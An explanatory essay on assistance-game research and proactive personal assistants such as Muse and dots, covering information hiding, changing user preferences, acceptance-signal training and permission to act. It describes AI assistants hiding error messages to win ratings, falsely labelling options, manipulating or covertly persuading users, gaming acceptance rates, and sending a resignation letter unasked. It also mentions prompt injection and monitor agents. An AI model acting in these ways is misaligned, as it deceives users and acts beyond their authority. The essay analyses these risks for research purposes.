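An action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second by discarding or scrambling part of the first.

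Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The programmer can see which versions are available but not which ones work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work, and it can remove versions from the list but can't send a message. Installing a version that works earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0.

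If four versions are available and only one works, a programmer who sees the full list has to guess, and gets an average reward of 0.25. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, the reward rises to 1. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every best pair of policies for this game, the assistant hides versions. The programmer doesn't have to know this, and can choose as if the list were complete.

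This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, because a programmer who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. The programmer can tell from the short list which versions work. Although each removal destroys information on its own, the policy as a whole adds it. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere.

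### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

In the CUDA game, the assistant hides versions because it knows something the programmer doesn't and has no other way to pass it on. An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere when the person plays their best. In another example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine, with an even chance of success, and can turn on logging first. The programmer then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so the programmer doesn't run it and earns 0. With a log, the programmer runs it only if the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns on logging, whereas RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages.

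An assistant may also interfere with what the person sees to find out what they want. Suppose somebody is choosing between two machines for a computing job. They care a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about whether the processor is made by Intel or AMD. Both machines have ordinary processors, so if the assistant describes them honestly, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. The assistant can instead falsely label one as a graphics machine to learn which type the person prefers, because it will later have to choose a machine for them.

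Getting the right brand now is worth 1 point, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant starts with no idea of either preference, the average score is 1 + 5 = 6 with honest labels and 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 with the false label. The person could make the lie unnecessary by using their choice as a code, where choosing the left-hand machine means "I prefer graphics machines", but hardly anyone would think of that. Letting the person say what they prefer is more realistic, but Emmons and colleagues are mainly interested in assistants that face so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

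People's mistakes provide another reason. Somebody has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results are:

| What the person reads | Values they compare | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average result |
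|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, overall | – | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

A person who learns from the manual that little is at stake becomes careless. The summary's advantage is small and depends on β. For a much less reliable person (β = 0.1), the manual is better, at 2.60 to 2.39. An assistant that misjudged this person's reliability could therefore hide the manual from someone who needed it. The calculation also ignores the manual's length, a more ordinary reason to prefer a summary.

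| Why the assistant interferes | When it no longer needs to |
|---|---|
| It knows something the person doesn't | It can send messages freely |
| It wants to learn a preference that honest options wouldn't reveal | The person uses their choices as a code, or both can send messages freely |
| The person makes costlier mistakes with more information | The person stops making mistakes |

Assuming that communication takes no effort is an idealisation, because reading takes time and people misunderstand what they read. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to remain relevant for assistants that can talk.

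They also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for only two of them. The assistant can hide products but not describe them. If the person picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which in effect makes the choice for them and raises the average value from 1.00 to 1.21. If the person always picks the highest number they can see, hiding four products lowers the average from 1.33 to 1.21, but hiding one raises it to 1.35. So even a careful person can benefit from a little filtering, as long as the assistant knows something they don't.

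### Telling a filter from a cover-up

A person who sees a short list can't tell from it whether the assistant removed options to help them or to steer them. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for their examples because a person who knows the assistant's policy may end up less certain, but not systematically wrong. Users of real assistants seldom know the policy, so this defence often won't apply.

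A practical check is whether hiding something would still work if the assistant admitted to it. Telling a programmer that it left out three versions that won't run on their machine does no harm and probably helps. Hiding an error message to get a better rating stops working once the rater finds out. The false label is harder to judge, because a person who knew that some labels were false would still have reason to pick the type they preferred in case the label was true, but could fairly object to being lied to.

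Hiding options also removes evidence that could show the assistant is wrong about what the person wants. A programmer might want a version that doesn't work in order to reproduce a customer's bug. If the assistant hides that version, the programmer can't choose it, and the assistant can't learn from the choice. This is a good reason for assistants to disclose when they interfere and let users override them, as Emmons and colleagues recommend, and here a "show all" button would be enough.

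### Bob, Diana and the same numbers

An assistant that hides nothing can still change what somebody wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Doing what Alice wants could now mean following either her first request or her second. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might also be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat vegetables.

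Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets θ change along with the state:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here θ includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as beliefs and moods. Each possible θ has a reward function that can evaluate any step, including steps taken while the person had a different θ.

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he sees them, he becomes a believer and values being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the assistant stops, he returns to his original views. Over five steps, the two simplest policies score as follows.

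| Whose judgement counts at each step | Never show | Always show | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 50 | 300 | Always show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Always show |
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Never show |
| Bob as he would have been without the assistant | 50 | −500 | Never show |

Most people would presumably choose one of the last two rules. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the assistant arrives, judging by his starting preferences means showing them to him forever, and persuading him to believe them again if he changes his mind.

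Those two rules also fail in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and being a poet wouldn't make him happy. If the assistant pushes him into writing poetry, he will hate it. Under the rule that uses his starting preferences, the assistant should push him and keep pushing, however miserable he becomes. It should leave him alone under the rule that uses what he wants at each step, which gave the worst answer for Bob but gives a better one for Derek.

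Diana's case suggests that no formula could settle the matter. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. These are the same as Bob's numbers, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other assistant to leave Bob alone.

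A designer could instead rely on what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. That probably gives the right answers for Bob and Diana, but only because the designer has already decided which version of each person to trust. No one can observe these idealised preferences directly, and a machine would need a correct account of every bias in people's judgement to infer them.

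Carroll and colleagues also consider more cautious rules. One allows the assistant to act only if the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Another allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Both rules protect Bob and Derek, but they also leave Diana on the sofa. Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans does not solve the problem either. Converting Bob increases the assistant's reward only over three steps or more, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to offer clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

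This problem remains as the assistant learns more, unlike the uncertainty in earlier assistance games. It arises even in Carroll and colleagues' model, where the assistant already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Russell co-wrote both this paper and the one on hidden observations, so the people who developed assistance games have also identified some of their most serious difficulties.

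Existing systems already follow some of these rules, though nobody chose them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks count what the user wants at each moment. RLHF is closer to counting what the person thinks at the end, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Over months of use, though, RLHF relies on old preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the ratings don't update as users and the world change.

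### How much do chatbots change people?

Bob changes his mind after one step. Real people seem to be more stubborn, at least about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an assistant covertly argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income while people used it for other things. The arguments had little effect on people's views, but exposure was low. Only 44 per cent of the people in the covert group had even one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations over eight weeks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about occasional covert remarks than about an assistant that brings up a subject every day.

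People's attitudes to AI itself may be easier to shift. Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study, reports that flattering chatbots change how people feel about talking to one another. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions, found it more useful and told it more about themselves, whether or not it was personalised. Familiarity may explain some of these changes.

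These studies suggest a more likely version of Bob's problem. An assistant that maximises satisfaction at each moment can do better by that measure if its user comes to find other people tiring, even if nobody designed it to have that effect. The studies measured different things, though, so they don't prove that dependence is easier to create than a political opinion.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such effects directly. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the assistant against those they would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. It then caps both the total difference over a period and how fast that difference can grow. This is a looser form of Carroll and colleagues' rule against any influence. It would allow a few nudges to Diana, but also a little conspiracy material, because the caps limit the size of a change regardless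 of whether the change is good. Somebody also has to estimate what the person would have wanted without the assistant, which gets harder the longer they have used it.

Some people don't want the assistant to try to influence them at all. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents objected to AI that pushes a position, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or expected bias.

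### Are preferences the wrong target?

If no rule for combining preferences works, perhaps the assistant should aim at something other than satisfying them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and adapt them to what is available. Somebody in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to want what it offers. A theory that only explains how to satisfy preferences gives us no way to decide which ones deserve to be satisfied.

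Their objection allows for people who change their minds because they learn something. An assistant can aim at what such a person would want if they were better informed. The difficulty is with changes that don't make the person better informed, such as taking up a new way of life. In those cases, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are more rational, and an assistant that averages them must decide how much weight to give each period of the person's life.

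Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe how an assistant could gain reward by changing what people ask for. Suppose it gets a separate reward for each kind of task and tries to maximise the total. If helping with a novel gets it 3 points a day and sorting email gets it 9, it gains by persuading its user to give up the novel. They suggest an assistant that compares plans only when they involve the same tasks at the same times. It would then have a reason to do each task well but no reason to prefer one task to another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

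They mainly propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its role. A tool with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, while a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. The general assistant would stay aware of what it doesn't know about a person, help them with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard.

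A defender of preference inference can accept much of this. An assistant with perfect standards still has to find out whether its user wants coffee or tea, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it must learn each user's preferences. They accept reward learning for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They also concede that uncertainty about the reward may prevent some of the dangers they describe. Tan Zhi-Xuan, the paper's first author, also led the work on CLIPS, the assistant that used a player's words and moves to infer which door to unlock.

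A defender can also put the standards into the reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to judge a person's whole history with an assistant, an ordinary fixed reward function can express that choice, provided the state includes the history. The shared reward could then include a penalty for manipulation large enough to protect Bob. This answers the complaint that rewards can't represent such standards, but, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help anyone choose them.

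The role-based proposal faces the same choice. "Let values develop without manipulating them" requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence, and the numbers for Bob and Diana couldn't be used to draw that line. People's wishes about their own preferences are a promising source of evidence. If Diana installed the trainer because she knew she would resist it when tired, that is a reason to nudge her, and Bob never asked for anything similar. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to record such wishes, though they suggest adding one. An assistant could infer these wishes in much the same way as any other preference, which supports the defender's position. But they don't always show which influence is acceptable, since Alice asked the assistant to hold her to a diet and then withdrew the request.

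Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. *Position* (2026) shares their objection to preferences but doubts this remedy, because people with harmful values could negotiate standards that endorse those values. It calls for a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower, and accepts that this would rule out a great many of people's actual preferences. A related dispute concerns personal AI advisers designed around what their users aspire to be. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worries that more powerful parties could use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. Whether developers honour it matters a great deal when the company that sets an adviser's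 standards also profits from what its users come to want.

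## Personal assistants that choose tasks unasked

By the autumn of 2026, several companies offered assistants that read a person's email and calendar, look for useful tasks and start them without being asked. Meta announced Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September. LookOut had one possible goal to consider and three ways to respond, whereas these assistants have thousands of possible tasks, and their users have mostly not said which ones they want done.

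### What Muse and dots do

People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse makes unprompted suggestions based on details a person may have mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video they saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a menu for their dinner party and check their friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. If the person shares a larger goal, Muse draws up a plan and keeps working on it after they close the app.

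A dot is a personal OpenAI agent with its own computer in the cloud. When its owner isn't using it, it reads their connected apps with read-only tools. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, gives the example of a television whose price has fallen by $300 since its owner bought it a few weeks ago. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund if the owner agrees.

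The table summarises how the two companies describe their products.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the user | Conversations, connected apps | ChatGPT's memory, connected apps, feedback |
| What it starts unprompted | Suggestions, further steps towards a goal the user has shared | Reading connected apps, pointing out problems, preparing work |
| What needs approval | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | Purchases and other sensitive actions; users choose what it can do alone |
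| How users correct it | Tell it to forget something, change its access to an app, check a record of what it has done and plans to do | Give feedback, set rules, pause it, stop or redirect a task |

Both companies also have a second program check what the assistant is about to do. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse. It has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the person when necessary. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar check. The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* points out that Meta admits it has not solved prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the assistant in a web page or an email.

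Some users have confirmed that the assistants find tasks on their own, though the television refund is still only an example on a product page. In *Dots opens up* (2026), Ortiz describes having been one of the biggest sceptics about such agents, then clicking on the tab for dots at random and setting one up. Without further input, it began sending notices about things it had spotted, which amazed Ortiz. The investor and blogger M. G. Siegler tried both products and, in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), reports daily prompts from such agents. These included reminders to answer a message by the deadline it mentioned, and emails from elsewhere in the inbox that helped to answer a question. Both accounts are first-hand, but they come from enthusiasts who write about technology, and neither writer counted the useless prompts.

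Siegler also warns that people will turn an assistant off if it contacts them too often or seems to know too much. The rivals Siegler lists face the same problem. They include xAI's GrokBot, Copilot, Anthropic's Duet, and Instinct, a start-up whose assistant messages new users from the beginning to tell them what it can do.

It can be hard for users to check what an assistant knows about them. A dot starts with ChatGPT's memory, which used to be a list of facts. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT now writes a profile of each user in prose and updates it in the background. The score for taking people's preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes. The profile can include things ChatGPT has inferred, and OpenAI admits that users can't see all of it, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. In the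 original assistance game, the person can work out what the assistant believes and choose an action that corrects it, but a dot's owner may not find out about a wrong belief until it leads to a bad suggestion.

### Learning from 1,000 simulated people

A new assistant has to decide when to interrupt before it knows anything about its user, and early mistakes may lead the user to switch it off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by first training an assistant on simulated people. Their system represents five kinds of preference about unrequested help.

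| Preference | Example |
|---|---|
| When help is welcome | Mention deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays |
| What matters most | Put saving energy before convenience |
| How much the assistant does alone | Ask before spending more than $50 |
| How it communicates | Keep replies brief and leave out explanations |
| How it adapts to the surroundings | Light the bedroom differently from the living room |

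They produced the training data in four steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult profiles from a collection based on US census statistics.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each profile.
3. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed some help. A language model playing the person judged whether the proposal was appropriate, gave reasons and described the response they would have preferred.
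4. After each block of proposals, the simulated person summarised what had been helpful or disruptive, and these notes influenced their later reactions.

This gave about 100,000 examples. Work took up 24 per cent of the simulated activities, compared with 6.5 per cent for similar people in the American Time Use Survey, and travel took up 8 per cent instead of 17. Five human raters judged a sample of the preferences and marked 67 per cent as usable, 25 per cent as borderline and 8 per cent as unusable. The preferences therefore seem plausible, but plausible simulated users aren't always useful for training. In Suh and colleagues' writing tests, practising with a language model that had only been told to play a person gave no detectable improvement.

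Xuan and colleagues then trained a language model small enough to run on a phone. It learned to recognise which of the five preferences mattered in a situation and to write a suitable response. This training happens once, and everybody starts with the same model.

The model adapts to each user through *activation steering*, which changes its behaviour without retraining it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, such as brevity, and push the activations along it. In its basic form, the method replaces the activations $h$ with

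$$h' = h + \sum_c \alpha_c v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the direction for preference $c$ and $\alpha_c$ is how strongly to apply it. Xuan and colleagues keep separate directions and strengths for the five kinds of preference, and the user's feedback adjusts them. If somebody keeps dismissing reminders while they cook, for instance, the system can give more weight to timing. All of this happens on the user's device, and because the underlying model stays the same, it is easy to undo.

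In simulations, steering worked about as well as RLHF. Xuan and colleagues also tested the system on 34 people in scenarios like those on a phone. Participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and they reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. Their preference is better evidence than their ratings, which can rise because people get used to an assistant, as *Tailored to you* found with chatbots that weren't personalised.

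The strengths $\alpha_c$ estimate part of the user's goal θ, but they aren't a belief in the assistance-game sense. When someone dismisses a reminder, they may dislike its timing or reminders in general. A Bayesian assistant would assign a probability to each explanation and wait for more evidence. An assistant with a single set of strengths has to adjust them one way or the other, although later feedback can reverse the change.

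### ProAgent: help through a pair of glasses

An email assistant can't tell that its user is standing at a bus stop. *ProAgent*, a system for smart glasses, tries to infer what help somebody needs from where they are and what is happening around them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, describe how it works:

1. Sensors that use little power, such as those for location, motion and sound, stay on all the time. The camera uses much more power, so the system takes pictures more often only when the other sensors suggest that something relevant is happening.
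2. The system combines what the sensors detect with information about the user's longer-term preferences.
3. A model that processes both images and text decides whether the user needs help, what kind, and which tools to use, such as a bus timetable.
4. A final stage filters out unnecessary interruptions and uses feedback to adapt to the user.

The first step affects what the assistant can infer. Taking fewer pictures made little difference when people stayed still, but when they moved around, the system could miss the moment they needed help. The third step is also difficult. When Yang and colleagues gave existing models ten examples each, the models interrupted people who didn't need help and missed others who did.

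ProAgent predicted when help was needed with up to 27.7 per cent higher accuracy than the best earlier methods, and had up to 20.5 per cent fewer false detections. In a study of 20 people, 17 (85 per cent) were satisfied with it and willing to use it in daily life. With so few people, the true figure for similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. Neither result shows whether the glasses made people better off, because the study measured satisfaction and willingness to use them, and the accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that mark when help was needed.

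Many of ProAgent's uses involve giving information rather than taking action. At a bus stop, it could display "Next bus in 4 minutes" or "Would you like help with the bus?" Suppose the arrival time is worth 3 to someone who needs it, reading either message reduces the benefit by 0.2, and answering the question reduces it by another 0.5.

| Message | Person needs the time | Person doesn't need it |
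|---|---|---|
| Bus time | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Offer of help, with a reply | 2.3 | −0.7 |

Showing the bus time is better than asking in both cases. LookOut's question could prevent an unwanted appointment form, but a question here has no bad action to prevent and takes as much attention as the answer. With these numbers, the assistant should show the time rather than stay silent if the probability that the person needs it is above 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

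### What an accepted suggestion is worth

The easiest training signal to collect for assistants like these is whether people accept their suggestions. Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier system, Proactive Agent, that used people's decisions to accept or reject help to learn when to offer it. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes dots as learning continuously from feedback. Meta may train on records of people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out, but neither company's description specifies what counts as a success.

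Accepting a suggestion is weak evidence that it was useful. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions are useful. People accept 90 per cent of the useful ones and, because tapping "yes" is easy, 80 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance raises the probability that a suggestion was useful from 0.50 to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

The signal can also favour the wrong suggestions. For example, an assistant might be able to remind someone of a dentist's appointment, draft a one-word reply to a colleague or claim a refund after a price drop. Reading a suggestion takes 10 cents' worth of attention in this example, where all the figures are illustrative.

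| Suggestion | Accepted and done | Would have been done anyway | Value when done | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dentist | 95% | 95% | $50.00 | −$0.10 |
| Reply "Thanks!" | 90% | 0% | $0.10 | −$0.01 |
| Claim the refund | 20% | 1% | $40.00 | +$7.50 |

The net benefit of a suggestion is the increase in how often the task gets done, multiplied by the task's value, minus the 10 cents. Only the refund is worth suggesting. The dentist's appointment is valuable, but the person already remembered it, so the reminder adds nothing.

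Suppose training gives the assistant 1 point for each acceptance and takes away 1 point for each dismissal. The reminder earns 0.9 points on average, the reply earns 0.8 and the refund loses 0.6. Silence earns 0. The assistant learns to send reminders that nobody needs and never to mention refunds. The Minecraft assistant that learned to stand still had a similar problem, as most of its early blocks lost points. But it received the right reward for each block, whereas the reward here is wrong.

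Timing makes this worse. Suppose half of the refund suggestions arrive during meetings, when people accept 5 per cent of them, and half arrive in the evening, when people accept 35 per cent. An evening suggestion has an average net benefit of $13.50 but still loses 0.3 points on average. The assistant should learn to wait until the evening, but if the signal treats every dismissal as a rejection of the task, the assistant learns to stop suggesting refunds.

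An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate without becoming more useful. It could make suggestions when people are tired, phrase them so that refusing feels rude, or put "yes" where people usually tap. An assistant can learn to do these things if its training rewards them, even if no designer wanted it to.

A better target is the difference a suggestion makes. For a suggestion $x$ in a situation $c$, this is

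$$\Delta(x,c) = E[U \mid \text{suggest } x, c] - E[U \mid \text{stay silent}, c]$$

where $U$ is how well things turn out for the person, including the attention they spent. The assistant can estimate Δ by occasionally keeping quiet at random when it would otherwise have made a suggestion, then comparing what happens. Mobile health researchers already do this with prompts. For the dentist's appointment, people would turn up equally often with and without the reminder, so the assistant would learn to stop sending it.

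This method needs a lot of data. The assistant would need roughly 40 price drops with a suggestion and 40 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 1 per cent. That is more price drops than most people encounter in years, so the company would have to combine data from many users, which makes privacy harder to protect. Staying silent at random about something like a missed dose of medicine would also be wrong.

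Developers can collect other evidence more easily. They can check whether people later undo what they accepted, as Ellis and colleagues did when they counted the characters that programmers deleted. They can also ask about a small sample of suggestions a week later, when people know how things turned out. When people dismiss a suggestion, developers can let them choose a reason, such as "not now", "already done", "not useful" or "don't look at this". Each reason should change a different one of the assistant's beliefs. "Not now" is evidence about timing, while "don't look at this" is about what the assistant may read. But even one extra tap takes some effort, so the assistant should ask for a reason only occasionally.

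### Preferences and permission

Even if an assistant knew exactly what would benefit someone, it might not be entitled to do it. Under the 2026 theory of governed proactive agency, an assistant can use the preferences it infers to decide what to propose, but its authority to act has to come from the person.

The calculation from the off-switch game doesn't include this distinction. Suppose an assistant has read a person's messages to friends and found a resignation letter among the person's drafts. It is 98 per cent sure the person wants to send it. Sending the letter is worth 10 if the assistant is right and −100 if it is wrong, which averages 7.8. Asking first is worth 9.8 if the person always answers correctly, minus the harm done by the interruption. If that harm is above 2, perhaps because the person is in an important meeting, then by this calculation the assistant should send the letter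 without asking.

Most people would object to this even if the assistant turned out to be right. The person wanted to resign but had not yet decided to, and may have wanted to choose the day or tell their manager in person. A larger penalty for being wrong would change the result in this case, but under any finite penalty the assistant would still act without asking if it were confident enough or if interrupting the person were disruptive enough.

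A more general reason is that people write drafts to find out what they think, and complain to friends about jobs they intend to keep. If an assistant could treat such evidence as permission, anything people wrote might prompt it to act, and they would have to be careful even in private notes. They would then reveal less about what they want, which would make the assistant worse at helping them.

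One way to build in the distinction is to limit the assistant to a set $M$ of actions that the person has authorised, which always includes asking and doing nothing. It then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in M} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(a;\theta)$$

New evidence changes the belief $b$ and therefore which authorised action looks best, but it never adds an action to $M$. Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown commands in much the same way, ranking them above any amount of task value.

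An obvious objection is that requiring approval for everything defeats the purpose of the assistant. Suppose it does 40 small tasks a day, each saving the person 20 seconds, and each approval takes 15 seconds. The tasks save 13 minutes and 20 seconds, but the approvals take up 10 minutes of that. People with 40 requests to approve will also stop reading them, and approving requests unread provides no protection, as Wängberg and colleagues' analysis of the off-switch game implies. Some opportunities will also expire while the person is asleep and can't approve them.

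This is a good objection to asking every time, but not to the principle, because people can give permission in advance. Someone might allow their assistant to claim any refund under $50 and archive any newsletter. If such a rule takes a minute to write, it has saved that much time after four tasks. Muse's users already choose whether it can only read their email or also send it, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells owners that they choose what a dot can do on its own. An assistant can also use its inferences to propose a rule. If somebody has approved twelve refund claims in a row, the assistant could ask whether to file small ones automatically, though the earlier approvals aren't themselves permission to do so.

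When a task does need approval, the assistant can do most of the work first. The dot in OpenAI's story had already written the forgotten invoice, so the tester could approve the document rather than a vague offer to help with billing. This saves time and should make mistakes easier to catch. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, people accepted fewer wrong moves when they saw exactly which piece the model had placed.

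Even with advance permission, the assistant still has to infer what a rule covers. "Deal with my bills" clearly covers paying the usual electricity bill, but it may not cover switching to another supplier. Reading every rule broadly would let the assistant take on authority that the rule was meant to limit, while reading every rule narrowly would bring back the 40 requests. It seems reasonable for the assistant to read rules broadly when an action is easy to undo and narrowly when it isn't, and to show people its interpretation of a rule before first relying on it.

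A user also can't give permission for other people. The friends who told their host about their allergies before a dinner party didn't agree to share that information with Meta. At work, the problem can be that too few people find out. Reynar, whose company sells a competing product for teams, imagines a supplier that emails an office manager to bring forward the renewal date of a software contract. The office manager's dot may well notice the change and report it. But the colleague who planned to cancel some licences before the old date may not find out, because that colleague's dot reads a different inbox.
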